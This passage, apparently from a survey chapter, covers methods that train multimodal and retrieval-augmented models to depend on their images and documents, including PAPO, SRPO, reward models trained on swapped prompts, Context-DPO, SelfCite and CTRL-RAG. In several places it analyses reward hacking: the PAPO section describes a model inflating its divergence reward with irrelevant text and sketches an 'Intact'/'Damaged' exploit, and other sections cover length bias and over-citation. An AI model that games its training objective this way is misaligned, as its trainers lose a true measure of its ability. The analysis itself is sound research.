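With the preference losses above, the model learns mostly from responses collected in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses throughout training and learns from the rewards they receive. When a question has a checkable answer, such as a geometry problem whose solution is a number, a program can give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this setting, has the model answer each question several times and compares the responses. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of five responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. GRPO makes every token of a response more likely if the advantage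 is positive and less likely if it is negative. It also limits the size of each update and penalizes drift from a reference model. A variant called DAPO drops this penalty and avoids questions on which the responses are all correct or all wrong, because every advantage is then zero.

Like cross-entropy, this reward is the same for a lucky guess as for a careful reading of the picture.

### Adding the contrast to the objective

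In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Guo and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on about 39,000 problems with pictures, then sorted 200 of its errors by hand. In 67% of them, the model had misread the picture, for example by assigning the label x to the wrong side of a figure. The rest were errors in reasoning or calculation, or final answers that contradicted the reasoning.

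Their method, PAPO, adds a comparison of inputs to GRPO or DAPO:

1. The model writes five responses to a question with its true picture, and a program checks the answers.
2. PAPO divides a copy of the picture into small patches and blackens each patch with a probability of 60%.
3. The model computes the probability of the same tokens again with the masked picture, without writing anything new.
4. The update raises the usual GRPO objective plus a term for the divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

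With $x$ as the true input and $x'$ as the masked one, the full objective is

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{PAPO}} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x')\big] - \eta_1 H\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big] - \eta_2 H\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x')\big]$$

The weight $\gamma$ is usually 0.01 or 0.02. The last two terms penalize entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's next token is. Some versions of PAPO omit these terms.

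Wang and colleagues describe the divergence as information gain. They estimate it with the formula $r - \ln r - 1$, where $r$ is the probability under the true picture divided by the probability under the masked one. (The standard estimator uses the inverse ratio.) Both versions are zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive whenever they differ, so the term can reward a token that the true picture makes less likely. The term applies to wrong responses as well as correct ones, so only the answer check favours correct ones.

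### What the gains are measured against

The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks, with one vision-heavy subset counted separately. The gains are relative, so a rise from 50% to 55% counts as 10%.

| Baseline | Baseline accuracy | With PAPO | Gain, all tests | Gain, vision-dependent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.9% | 49.9% | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| GRPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.8% | 61.7% | 4.4% | 8.0% |
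| GRPO, Qwen3-VL-2B | 46.8% | 49.3% | 5.3% | 6.3% |
| DAPO, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 52.4% | 55.2% | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| DAPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.0% | 63.2% | 17.5% | 19.1% |

PAPO helped in every comparison, and it helped more when the question could not be answered from its text. On the 7B model trained with GRPO, however, three-quarters of the gain on vision-dependent questions came from one counting test, where the score rose from 73.9% to 89.8%.

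The 17.5% gain is misleading because the DAPO baseline collapsed during training and finished below plain GRPO. When Wang and colleagues added an entropy penalty to that baseline, its accuracy rose from 55.0% to 62.3%, only 0.9 points below PAPO. The penalty accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the gain. PAPO's remaining lead was slightly smaller on the vision-dependent tests (0.7 points) than on the others (1.1 points), the opposite of what we would expect if PAPO improved perception.

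A similar problem affects the GRPO comparison on the 7B model, where PAPO had entropy penalties and the baseline did not. Removing the penalty for drifting from the reference model was enough to raise GRPO to 61.3%, and PAPO without that penalty reached 61.5%. The cleanest evidence comes from the GRPO comparisons on the two smaller models, where PAPO gained 2.0 and 2.5 points without an entropy penalty.

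Perception errors fell by 30.5%, which is more direct evidence that the model reads images better. In a follow-up, Wang and colleagues took 60 questions on which the GRPO model had misread the picture. PAPO answered 41% of them correctly, misread the picture on 24%, and made a different kind of error on 25%. The follow-up did not include a second attempt by the GRPO model as a control, and that attempt would probably have corrected some of the answers too.

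### Raising the divergence without seeing better

The reward for a correct answer cannot exceed 1, but the divergence has no upper limit, because a token's probability under the masked picture can approach zero. A model could begin every response with "Intact" for a true picture and "Damaged" for a masked one. If "Intact" had a probability of 0.999 with the true picture and 0.001 with the masked one, its contrast would be 6.9, more than twice that of "green" in the earlier banana example, even though the word is irrelevant to the question.

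In the collapse that Wang and colleagues observed, with $\gamma = 0.02$ and no entropy penalty, the 7B model began to fill its reasoning with unrelated words and numbers. GPT-4.1-mini rated its responses about 18% less relevant to the question than those of the GRPO model. The divergence also varied 8.4 times as much from token to token, which suggests that the model was increasing the divergence by writing unpredictable text. The training reward fell, and entropy rose with both pictures.

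The double entropy loss addresses that rise in entropy by penalizing unpredictable text under both the true and masked pictures. It prevented the collapse and gave an average accuracy of 61.7%. Penalizing entropy under the true picture alone also prevented the collapse (61.1%), as did a stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model (60.4%). Penalizing entropy under the masked picture alone only delayed the collapse.

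But the divergence can still grow when entropy is low. A model that confidently writes "Intact" for one picture and "Damaged" for the other has almost no entropy with either picture. The double entropy loss therefore discourages the form of exploitation that occurred without ruling out others, and it works only if $\gamma$ is kept small. With $\gamma$ at 0.04, even the 3B model collapsed despite this loss, and its average accuracy fell to 34.4%.

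*To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) raises the same objection to maximizing a divergence in text-only reasoning and adds that the estimate gets noisier as responses get longer. It replaces the divergence with a bounded score.

How the picture is masked also affects the results. On the 3B model, average accuracy was 49.3% with 60% of the patches masked, 48.9% with 80% masked, and 48.5% with a black picture, compared with 47.9% for GRPO. Black pictures also led to collapse sooner, as one would expect if they are the easiest to recognize. Random masks worked better than masks aimed at the most prominent objects.

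The later *CFPO* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless returns to targeted removal, but intervenes inside the model instead of on the picture. It finds the parts of the picture that get unusually strong attention from the question's tokens, and replaces the information from those parts with an average over the whole picture. Training then maximizes the divergence between the normal and altered predictions. The paper reports gains of 1.3 to 2.1% over PAPO.

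Although Yu and colleagues call this a "rigorous causal guarantee", it does not ensure that the reasoning rests on valid evidence, because the model's own attention selects what to remove. If the model attends to the wrong side of a triangle, increasing the divergence makes its answer depend more on that side, and only the answer check discourages this.

### Using the contrast to assign credit

PAPO applies its term to every token, although few tokens depend on the picture. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) compared a model's predictions with and without the picture for about a million reasoning tokens. The most dependent 3.2% of tokens accounted for 74.1% of the total dependence.

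Several methods use the contrast between true and altered inputs to decide which tokens a reward should affect most. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced VPPO, which gives more weight to responses that depend more on the picture and updates only the tokens in each response that depend on it most. *PRPO* (2026) also checks whether slight noise changes a token's probabilities, since a model that has read the picture should be sensitive to heavy damage but not to tiny changes.

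Structured Role-aware Policy Optimization (SRPO) assigns credit differently to two parts of a response. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the model first describe the relevant parts of the picture and then reason from its description. In tests on untrained models, masking the picture lowered the log-probability of description tokens by 0.20 to 0.29 on average, but that of reasoning tokens by only 0.01 to 0.05. Removing the description lowered the log-probability of reasoning tokens by 0.13 to 0.27. Reasoning can depend on the picture indirectly, through the description, and this dependence would not show up if one only compared responses with and without the picture masked.

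SRPO then works as follows:

1. For each description token, compute the contrast $\delta$ between the true and masked pictures. For each reasoning token, compute the contrast between the input with the description and the input without it.
2. Turn the contrast into a score, $s = e^{\delta}$ if the response has a positive advantage and $s = e^{-\delta}$ if it has a negative one.
3. Compare the score with the response's average score $\bar{s}$ to get a weight, $w = 1 + \lambda(s - \bar{s})$, and keep the weight within fixed positive limits.
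4. Multiply the response's advantage by $w$ for that token.

Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$, the average score is 1, and a token is twice as likely with the true picture as with the masked one. The token's weight is 1.5 in a correct response and 0.75 in a wrong one, so SRPO reinforces it more strongly when the answer is right and penalizes it less when the answer is wrong.

This design avoids PAPO's main weakness. SRPO treats the weights as constants during each update, so the model gains nothing directly by inflating the contrast. The weights are also always positive, so SRPO never rewards a token in a wrong response for depending on the picture. But SRPO penalizes misreadings lightly. If a model mistakes a blurry scooter for a bicycle, the word "bicycle" may depend heavily on the picture, and SRPO then penalizes that word less than the others, even though that word caused the error.

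The next table gives average scores on nine benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues trained GRPO, DAPO and SRPO on the same data with the same prompts. The PAPO and VPPO results mostly come from published models, which used their own prompts.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.2 | 49.6 | 57.4 |
| GRPO | 43.0 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| DAPO | 43.8 | 52.3 | 59.2 |
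| PAPO with GRPO | 45.5 | 51.6 | 58.1 |
| PAPO with DAPO | 45.9 | 52.5 | 58.6 |
| VPPO | – | 53.3 | 60.5 |
| SRPO | 48.1 | 55.0 | 62.3 |
| SRPO without uncertainty penalty | 44.1 | 50.7 | – |

SRPO did best on all three models. PAPO kept a clear advantage only on the smallest one, and on Qwen3-VL-8B its DAPO version scored below ordinary DAPO.

The last row raises the same concern as PAPO's regularized baseline. SRPO includes a penalty on improbable tokens, similar to an entropy penalty, and without it the 7B model scored no higher than with GRPO. With the penalty in place, removing the weights for description tokens lowered the 7B score from 55.0 to 51.6, so the weights do matter. But there is no result for GRPO with only the penalty added, so SRPO's full lead over GRPO may overstate the benefit of the contrast.

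SRPO also had the lowest accuracy of the three methods when masked or mismatched pictures replaced the true ones. Jiang and colleagues caution that a larger drop in accuracy does not prove better perception, because the model may just be more easily disrupted. They therefore had two language models check the descriptions for 100 questions from each of three benchmarks. Compared with DAPO, SRPO's descriptions covered 2 to 5 percentage points more of the relevant facts, and the share with a visual error was 3 to 14 points lower. Coverage rose as errors fell, so the model did not reduce its errors by describing less.

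### Making the picture necessary

A model trained with pictures can score higher without getting better at reading them. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3B model with ordinary GRPO on geometry problems, once with the real pictures and once with plain grey images instead. They tested both versions with real pictures. Training with real pictures raised accuracy by 23.8 points, and training with grey images raised it by 12.5. On a 7B model, training with grey images produced 78% of the gain from training with real pictures. The models had apparently become better at using the information they could already extract from pictures.

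Longer training even weakened perception. Over 400 steps with real pictures, the 3B model's accuracy on the geometry problems rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but its score on a test of locating named points in a plot fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

Ye and colleagues changed the problems instead of the objective. They drew pairs of plots with one relevant difference. In one pair, the model had to find the x-coordinate of the lowest point, which was −1 in one plot and 6 in the other. Before this training, the 7B model could almost never answer without the picture. After 100 steps of ordinary GRPO, its accuracy on plots with 20 points rose from 42.5% to 87.5%, although it had trained only on plots with 8 or 12 points. After 30 steps, the version trained on real plots had reached 74%, while a version trained on grey images had gained essentially nothing.

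This is the reinforcement learning counterpart of supervised training on minimal pairs. GRPO never compares the two plots, but a model that ignores them earns almost no reward for its answers. The result suggests that an added contrast is unnecessary when solving the problems requires the picture. However, the experiment did not test PAPO or SRPO, and plots are much simpler than photographs.

Other methods put the comparison into the reward. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model answer questions about a video and an altered version of it. A correct answer about the original receives a higher reward if the model's answers about the altered video correctly reflect the change. *CARGO-VL* (2026) rewards a model for answering when the picture, the text or both support an answer, and for declining when neither does. These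 rewards compare answers rather than probabilities, so they have a maximum, and a model cannot keep raising them by making its text less likely under the altered input.

### Reward models trained on swapped prompts

Open-ended requests have no answer that a program can check, so their rewards usually come from a reward model trained on human preferences. That model may itself neglect the prompt. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested reward models that score solutions to mathematical problems. When one of these models chose the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it. This may be partly because a solution often restates its problem. The reward models still made some use of the question, since a mismatched question or changed numbers altered their scores more than removing the question did.

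In ordinary preference data, both responses address the same prompt, so a reward model can learn which kind of response people prefer without relating it to the prompt. If 80% of the preferred responses are longer, counting words gives 80% accuracy. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, remove this shortcut by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts, under three rules:

- If both responses were written for the prompt, the original human preference stands.
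- If only one was written for the prompt, that one wins.
- If neither was, the result is a tie.

For the prompt "How do I ripen a banana?", a brief answer about bananas now beats a long, well-formatted answer about tax returns, even if people rejected the brief answer in its original pair. Two answers about tax returns tie under the banana prompt, although one beats the other under their original prompt. The loss for a tie is half the two-way loss for paired images, so it is lowest when the reward model favours neither response. A general preference for length or formatting therefore raises the loss.

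Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 pairs and added only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranked wrongly or with low confidence, which brought the total to 2.4 million. Accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better response higher, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose most on difficult conversations, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but fell on reasoning, from 94.6% to 90.6%.

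They also trained language models with each reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, while the unadjusted rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%. Answers became 29% shorter. ODIN, an earlier method that corrects only for length, reached an adjusted rate of 48.3%, so most of the improvement could have come from removing the preference for length. The ties contributed little, since the adjusted rate was 51.7% without them.

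Training on swapped prompts can also reduce a reward model's bias towards features other than length. In another test, Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred responses in the training data. The ordinary reward model learned to favour the phrase, and the one trained on swapped prompts was less affected.

A response to another prompt is usually as easy to reject as an unrelated photograph, because the reward model only has to recognize the topic, not check the facts. Even a false or flattering answer that is on topic beats a true answer to a different question. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Crome, which trains the reward model to treat two responses as tied when the prompt is irrelevant to both. Crome also uses a language model to make a response better or worse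 in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and trains the reward model to prefer the better version.

In tests that used the same base model as *RRM* but less original data, RewardBench accuracy was 81.2% for an ordinary reward model, 82.5% with swapped prompts and 87.8% with Crome. On reasoning, the scores were 85.9%, 87.3% and 94.4%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash made the edits, so some of Crome's lead may reflect that model's knowledge. Crome scored 85.2% when a weaker open model, Gemma-3-27B, made the edits. Every version of Crome that included ties was more robust than the version with edits alone.

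Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, measure how well a small decoder can reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response. Using this score in training raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%. On its own, the score was higher for a good response than for a version padded with stylistic changes in 87.7% of cases, but it did no better than chance at distinguishing responses people had preferred from those they had rejected. The score could also be low for a proper refusal of a harmful request, because the refusal may look off-topic, so Lu and colleagues switch it off when it disagrees too strongly with the human preference.

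## Training text models to follow and cite documents

When a document contradicts what a model has learned, either may be wrong. *ClashEval* (2024) describes how a model can repeat a false document or keep its own wrong answer when the document is correct. Context-aware decoding pushes every answer towards the document during generation. Training can build the same tendency into the weights and can also teach a model to cite the sentences it relies on.

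### Preferring the passage's answer

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, trained models to follow passages that contradict well-known facts. Their method works as follows:

1. Take facts about popular subjects from Wikidata, a public database, and link up to four of them in a chain. For example, the footballer Bobby Moore was a citizen of the United Kingdom, whose head of state is Charles III.
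2. Replace one or more links with something of the same type. Moore becomes a citizen of the United States, and its head of state becomes Željko Komšić.
3. Have GPT-4 write an accurate description of each subject, then swap the names in the text, including aliases. The rest of the passage stays true.
4. Write two responses that reason step by step. The preferred one follows the altered facts to "Željko Komšić", and the rejected one follows the real facts to "Charles III".
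5. Train with ordinary DPO, using the altered passage as the input for both responses.

The same procedure produced a benchmark, ConFiQA, with 6,000 questions each about single altered facts, chains with one altered link, and chains with every link altered. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the passage, before and after training.

| | Single fact | One altered link | Every link altered |
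|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 → 92.3 | 45.4 → 54.3 | 38.8 → 52.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 → 69.7 | 30.6 → 54.6 | 21.7 → 48.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 → 78.6 | 21.7 → 48.7 | 14.1 → 46.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 → 74.3 | 21.7 → 61.2 | 10.0 → 54.9 |

The gains are large. Qwen2-7B's average rose from 18.6% to 63.5%, but the headline figure of 280% for that model is an average of three relative gains, one of them from a starting point of 10%. GPT-4o, which Bi and colleagues tested without training, followed the passage on only 12.1% of the single-fact questions.

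Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses raised these scores by at most 2.1 points, and Bi and colleagues conclude that it cannot teach the general behaviour. But supervised training on swapped names worked well for Longpre and colleagues, so the fine-tuning here may have been too light.

Context-DPO compares two responses to one altered passage, whereas the conditional preference loss compares two inputs for one response. Let $c$ be the original passage and $c'$ the altered one, let $y$ and $y'$ be the answers they support, and let $s$ be the implicit reward as before. The two margins are

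$$\underbrace{s(c', y') - s(c', y)}_{\text{Context-DPO}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{s(c', y') - s(c, y')}_{\text{conditional preference loss}}$$

Context-DPO never uses the original passage. A model can therefore lower its loss by avoiding the familiar answer whatever the passage contains, and such a model would do badly on true passages. Bi and colleagues checked for damage by asking the models questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, without any passage. Scores changed by no more than 2.2 points, so the models had not lost their general knowledge. The check did not measure how the models treat true passages, and Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the method extensively on ordinary retrieval.

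### Comparing instructions as well as responses

A loss that uses both inputs removes this shortcut. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, developed one for instructions with several constraints, such as a required topic, format and style. Each training example has two instructions, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that differ in some of their constraints, and a suitable response to each, $y_1$ and $y_2$. The model should prefer the two matched combinations to the two mismatched ones. After simplification, the loss is

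$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IOPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(x_1, y_1) + s(x_2, y_2) - s(x_1, y_2) - s(x_2, y_1)\big)$$

The expression in brackets is the sum $M + M'$ that SymMPO and S-VCO reward for pairs of images. Each instruction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the partition functions cancel. However, IOPO puts the sum into a single logistic function, so a high value of one term can offset a negative value of the other. If $M = 3$ and $M' = -1$, the model ranks the responses to the second instruction in the wrong order, but the IOPO loss is only 0.13. SymMPO's pairwise loss, which treats the terms separately, would be 1.36.

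The next table gives accuracy on IFEval, a test whose instructions a program can check. Training used separate instructions.

| | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 74.3% |
| DPO | 52.7% | 71.5% |
| IOPO, comparing responses only | 56.7% | 77.9% |
| IOPO, comparing instructions only | 55.1% | 77.3% |
| IOPO | 59.9% | 78.2% |

IOPO beat DPO by about 7 points on both models. Most of that gain remains in the third row, where the model trains on the paired instructions but compares only responses. Also comparing instructions added another 3.2 points on Qwen2 and 0.3 on Llama, and about 1.5 points on average across all the tests. As with S-VCO, the paired data mattered more than the extra comparison. IOPO took 34 hours to train, compared with 26 for DPO, and used twice the memory.

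These results concern following instructions rather than relying on evidence. The same loss would work with two passages in place of the two instructions, and a model would then gain nothing by merely avoiding familiar answers.

### Rewarding a citation by removing it

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, hold the response fixed and change the document. They start with a model that adds the numbers of supporting sentences after each statement it writes. Let $C$ be the whole document, $r$ a statement and $E$ the sentences it cites. A good citation should be necessary, meaning that the statement becomes less likely when the cited sentences are removed:

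$$\text{Prob-Drop} = \log \pi(r \mid C) - \log \pi(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

It should also be sufficient, meaning that the statement stays likely when only the cited sentences remain:

$$\text{Prob-Hold} = \log \pi(r \mid E) - \log \pi(r \mid C)$$

Prob-Drop is the statement's input contrast, with the cited sentences missing from the altered input. The reward is the sum of the two scores. The probability under the whole document cancels, which leaves

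$$\text{reward} = \log \pi(r \mid E) - \log \pi(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

Suppose sentence 2 of a document states that a shipment of bananas left Ecuador on a Monday, and sentence 5 states that it reached Hamburg twelve days later. The model writes "The bananas arrived on a Saturday", which has a probability of 0.40 given the whole document. The table compares three possible citations.

| Cited sentences | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Prob-Drop | Prob-Hold | Reward |
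|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 2.08 | −2.30 | −0.22 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.22 | 3.22 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 3.00 | 0.12 | 3.11 |

Sentence 5 is necessary but not sufficient, so citing it alone gives a negative reward. Citing both relevant sentences gives the highest reward. Adding the irrelevant sentence 3 lowers the reward by only 0.11, which suggests that the reward only weakly discourages citing too much.

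SelfCite uses the reward in two ways. In best-of-N selection, which needs no training, the model proposes ten citations for each statement and keeps the one with the highest reward. Preference training teaches the model to prefer the response with the selected citations over the same response with its original citations. This training uses SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, on about 2,000 documents.

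LongBench-Cite uses GPT-4o to judge whether each statement's citations support it and whether they are all relevant, then combines the two judgements in an F1 score. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.8 before SelfCite, 77.5 with best-of-N selection, 77.9 with preference training and 79.1 with both. On one of the five datasets, Chuang and colleagues also tested selecting citations by each part of the reward. The score rose from 64.1 to 66.6 with Prob-Drop alone, 67.0 with Prob-Hold alone and 68.8 with their sum.

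The selected citations were slightly longer than the originals, and a model trained on them directly learned to over-cite. Its average citation length grew from 84 to 153 tokens, and its score on that dataset fell to 60.5, below the untrained model's. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter rejected citations, so that length no longer distinguished the preferred response. The score then reached 71.5. Training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 brought over-citation back, with citations of 195 tokens and a score of 64.4.

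The rejected citations also had to resemble the model's own mistakes. When Chuang and colleagues created the rejected citations by randomly shifting correct ones, the score dropped to 41.6.

SelfCite improves the model's citations but does not correct its statements. The correctness of its answers was 69.6 before preference training and 69.8 after it. If a statement is false, the reward favors citing the sentences that led the model to write it, which may help a reader find the mistake. Like any input contrast, the reward is also less informative about facts that the model can state without the document.

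### Rewarding the answer for using the document

Reinforcement learning can apply a similar contrast to the answer itself. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, give the model a question with a set of documents $D$, some of which ($D^+$) people have marked as supporting the answer. For each response, they remove the supporting documents one at a time and find the removal that hurts most:

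$$\mathcal{E}(y) = \log \pi(y \mid D) - \min_{d \in D^+} \log \pi(y \mid D \setminus \{d\})$$

The reward is $\mathcal{E}(y)/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the response. If $\mathcal{E}(y)$ is below a threshold, the reward is zero. For example, if a response of 100 tokens has a log-probability of −20 with all the documents and −50 without the most important one, its contrast $\mathcal{E}(y)$ is 30 and its reward is 3.

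Dividing by $\sqrt{T}$ is a compromise. Without a length correction, the model soon wrote repetitive answers that ran up to the length limit, and dividing by $T$ slowed learning. A response twice as long with twice the contrast still scores 41% higher, but repeated material usually adds little contrast.

Tan and colleagues also rescaled this reward to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplied it by a score of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer received no reward, however strongly it depended on the documents. They trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and tested each with and without written reasoning. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning, average accuracy on seven tests was 81.6% before reinforcement learning, 83.6% with a reward for correct answers alone, 83.8% with the contrast reward alone and 85.0% with the product of the two.

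One of the tests, PRGB, uses placeholders to stop models from answering from memory. Tan and colleagues report that the contrast improved scores on this test by more than 3 points in every comparison, but in their results the contrast alone beat the correctness reward by between 0 and 3.6 points in the four settings.

During training, the responses' perplexity with all the documents fell at first and then levelled off, while their perplexity without the key document kept rising. The contrast therefore kept growing later in training because the responses became less likely without that document. Training did not erase the knowledge stored in the model, since its accuracy without any documents stayed about the same.

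Other recent methods reward faithfulness without contrasting true and altered inputs. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) generate short questions whose answers a program can check against the context. They report improvements on 11 tasks, including some that require long answers.

*EvidenceRL* (2026) trains models to make medical diagnoses and rewards them both for agreeing with the evidence and for being correct. For Llama-3.2-3B, adding the evidence reward raised the grounding score from 0.564 to 0.770 but lowered the F1 score of its diagnoses from 0.575 to 0.545, so better grounding does not guarantee better diagnoses even when the evidence is genuine.

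### The cost of following a false document

Researchers disagree about what a model should do with a passage whose answer someone has swapped. Context-DPO rewards the model for giving the passage's answer. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) trains models to give the remembered answer instead. Its method, Knowledgeable-R1, has the model respond both with and without the retrieved text and compares the rewards, so that the model learns when to ignore the text. The paper reports a 22.89% improvement over earlier methods on counterfactual passages and no loss on accurate ones. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) treats declining to answer as the only correct response to such a passage.

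Whether a model should follow a document over its own beliefs depends on the task. A summary should report what a document claims even if the claim is false, but someone asking who the head of state is usually wants the true answer. Models report a document's claims less reliably when those claims conflict with their beliefs. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a model retrained to correct this problem was still faithful to only 86.7% of opposing sources, compared with 97.4% of confirming ones.

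For such factual questions, the best policy depends on how reliable the passage and the memory are. Suppose passages are right with probability $r$ and the model's memory with probability $m$, independently of each other. If the two disagree and exactly one is right, the probability that it is the passage is

$$\frac{r(1-m)}{r(1-m) + m(1-r)}$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $m = 0.8$, this is 0.69, so the model should follow the passage. If its memory of the subject is right 95% of the time, the figure falls to 0.32, and the model should not follow the passage. Context-DPO's training data correspond to $r = 1$ and cover famous subjects, on which memory is most reliable. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a matching pattern in practice, in which the same evidence can help on problems that a model finds hard and do harm on those it can already solve.

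Models often follow false passages even without special training. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested six models on multiple-choice questions that they answered correctly without any passage. A false passage led them to the wrong answer it supported in 75.4% of cases. A true passage that did not apply to the question misled them in 29.3%, although one model raised that average considerably and the other five ranged from 16% to 26%. On ConFiQA, by contrast, most models gave their memorized answers. The difference may come from ConFiQA's famous subjects, its open-ended answers, or both.

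More capable models are not reliably better at resisting misleading examples. *When Context Misleads* (2026) gave models examples in the prompt that followed a misleading rule, and measured how often the models answered according to reality instead. From the smallest Qwen3 model to one with 14 billion parameters, the score for learning from ordinary examples rose from 44.9% to 72.3%, but the score for resisting misleading ones fell from 27.6% to 24.1%. Among the frontier models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest resistance score, 55.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 13.6%.

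Training a model to follow its context can make its answers less accurate. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) reports that earlier methods reduced errors caused by models relying on memory over the context, but led them to accept more flawed passages. *ReCon* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared several reinforcement learning methods on RAMDocs, a set of questions with conflicting documents. Where the documents contradicted the model's memory, Trustworthy-Alignment, which rewards answers grounded in the context, scored 4.4 to 5.2 points below ordinary GRPO on all three models. Knowledgeable-R1 scored 3.1 to 5.1 points above GRPO.

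Training a model to resist misleading documents can also make it worse at handling documents that contradict each other. On another benchmark, ConflictBANK, Knowledgeable-R1 did 3.6 to 6.7 points worse than GRPO on such conflicts. Ma and colleagues argue that conflicts between documents and conflicts with the model's memory compete during training, because the kind that produces larger advantages dominates the updates. Their method, ReCon, tracks the average size of the advantages for each kind and gives extra attempts to the kind with the smaller average. These attempts branch off from a failed response at a point where the model suddenly became uncertain. With Qwen2.5-7B, ReCon scored 82.0 on conflicts between documents and 83.0 on conflicts with memory, compared with 78.4 and 74.2 for GRPO. Extra attempts given without regard to the kind of conflict helped only with conflicts between documents.

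### Teaching a model to recognize a missing answer

A passage can also be on topic without containing the answer. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built PFaithBench to test whether models notice this, using minimal pairs. Each of its 3,344 questions comes with a passage that contains the answer and a nearly identical one that lacks a key piece of information. The model should answer from the first and reply "I don't know" to the second.

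All 39 models in the study were prompted to use only the passage, but 35 answered without sufficient evidence much more often than they declined when the evidence was sufficient. Llama-3.1-8B answered 48.7% of the questions it should have declined and declined 8.7% of those it should have answered. Reasoning sometimes made unsupported answers more common. Qwen3.6-27B answered 27.9% of the unanswerable questions when it replied directly and 56.6% when it reasoned first. Some of the unsupported answers were correct because the model had learned them in training.

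To correct this, Zhang and colleagues trained models with GRPO and the following rewards:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage contains the answer | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Passage lacks the answer | −1 | −1 | +1 |

These rewards encourage some guessing. Suppose a model assigns probability $p$ to the passage containing the answer, and probability $q$ to answering correctly if it does. Answering earns more on average than abstaining when $p > 2/(3+q)$. Even a model with no chance of being right ($q = 0$) earns more on average by answering when $p$ is above two-thirds.

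Llama-3.1-8B's errors depended heavily on which combination of passages it was trained on, as the table shows. Multi-hop questions require several facts from the passage, and single-hop questions require one.

| Training data | Multi-hop: answered without evidence | Multi-hop: declined despite evidence | Single-hop: answered without evidence | Single-hop: declined despite evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
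| None | 56.6% | 6.5% | 45.4% | 6.0% |
| Answerable multi-hop, unanswerable single-hop | 63.4% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 61.7% |
| Answerable single-hop, unanswerable multi-hop | 3.3% | 95.6% | 83.2% | 1.1% |
| Both versions of each question | 18.1% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 7.7% |

In the second and third rows, the model mostly learned which kind of question to decline, a shortcut similar to recognizing a damaged photograph. Training on both versions of each question removed this shortcut. Aharoni and colleagues had used random passages to teach a model to abstain almost perfectly, but a random passage is much easier to recognize than one missing a single fact.

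*GRACE* (2026) requires the model to first choose explicitly whether to answer from the evidence. If it chooses wrongly, it receives only a small reward for correct formatting. If it correctly chooses to answer, it receives a larger reward when its quotation and answer match the reference versions.

Training a model to notice when a passage lacks the answer does not teach it to notice when the passage's answer is false. Part of PFaithBench uses passages that contradict real-world facts, and the correct response is the passage's false answer. Llama-3.1-8B followed 29.6% of these passages before training on both versions of each question and 47.0% afterward.

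## Sycophancy, and telling good evidence from pressure

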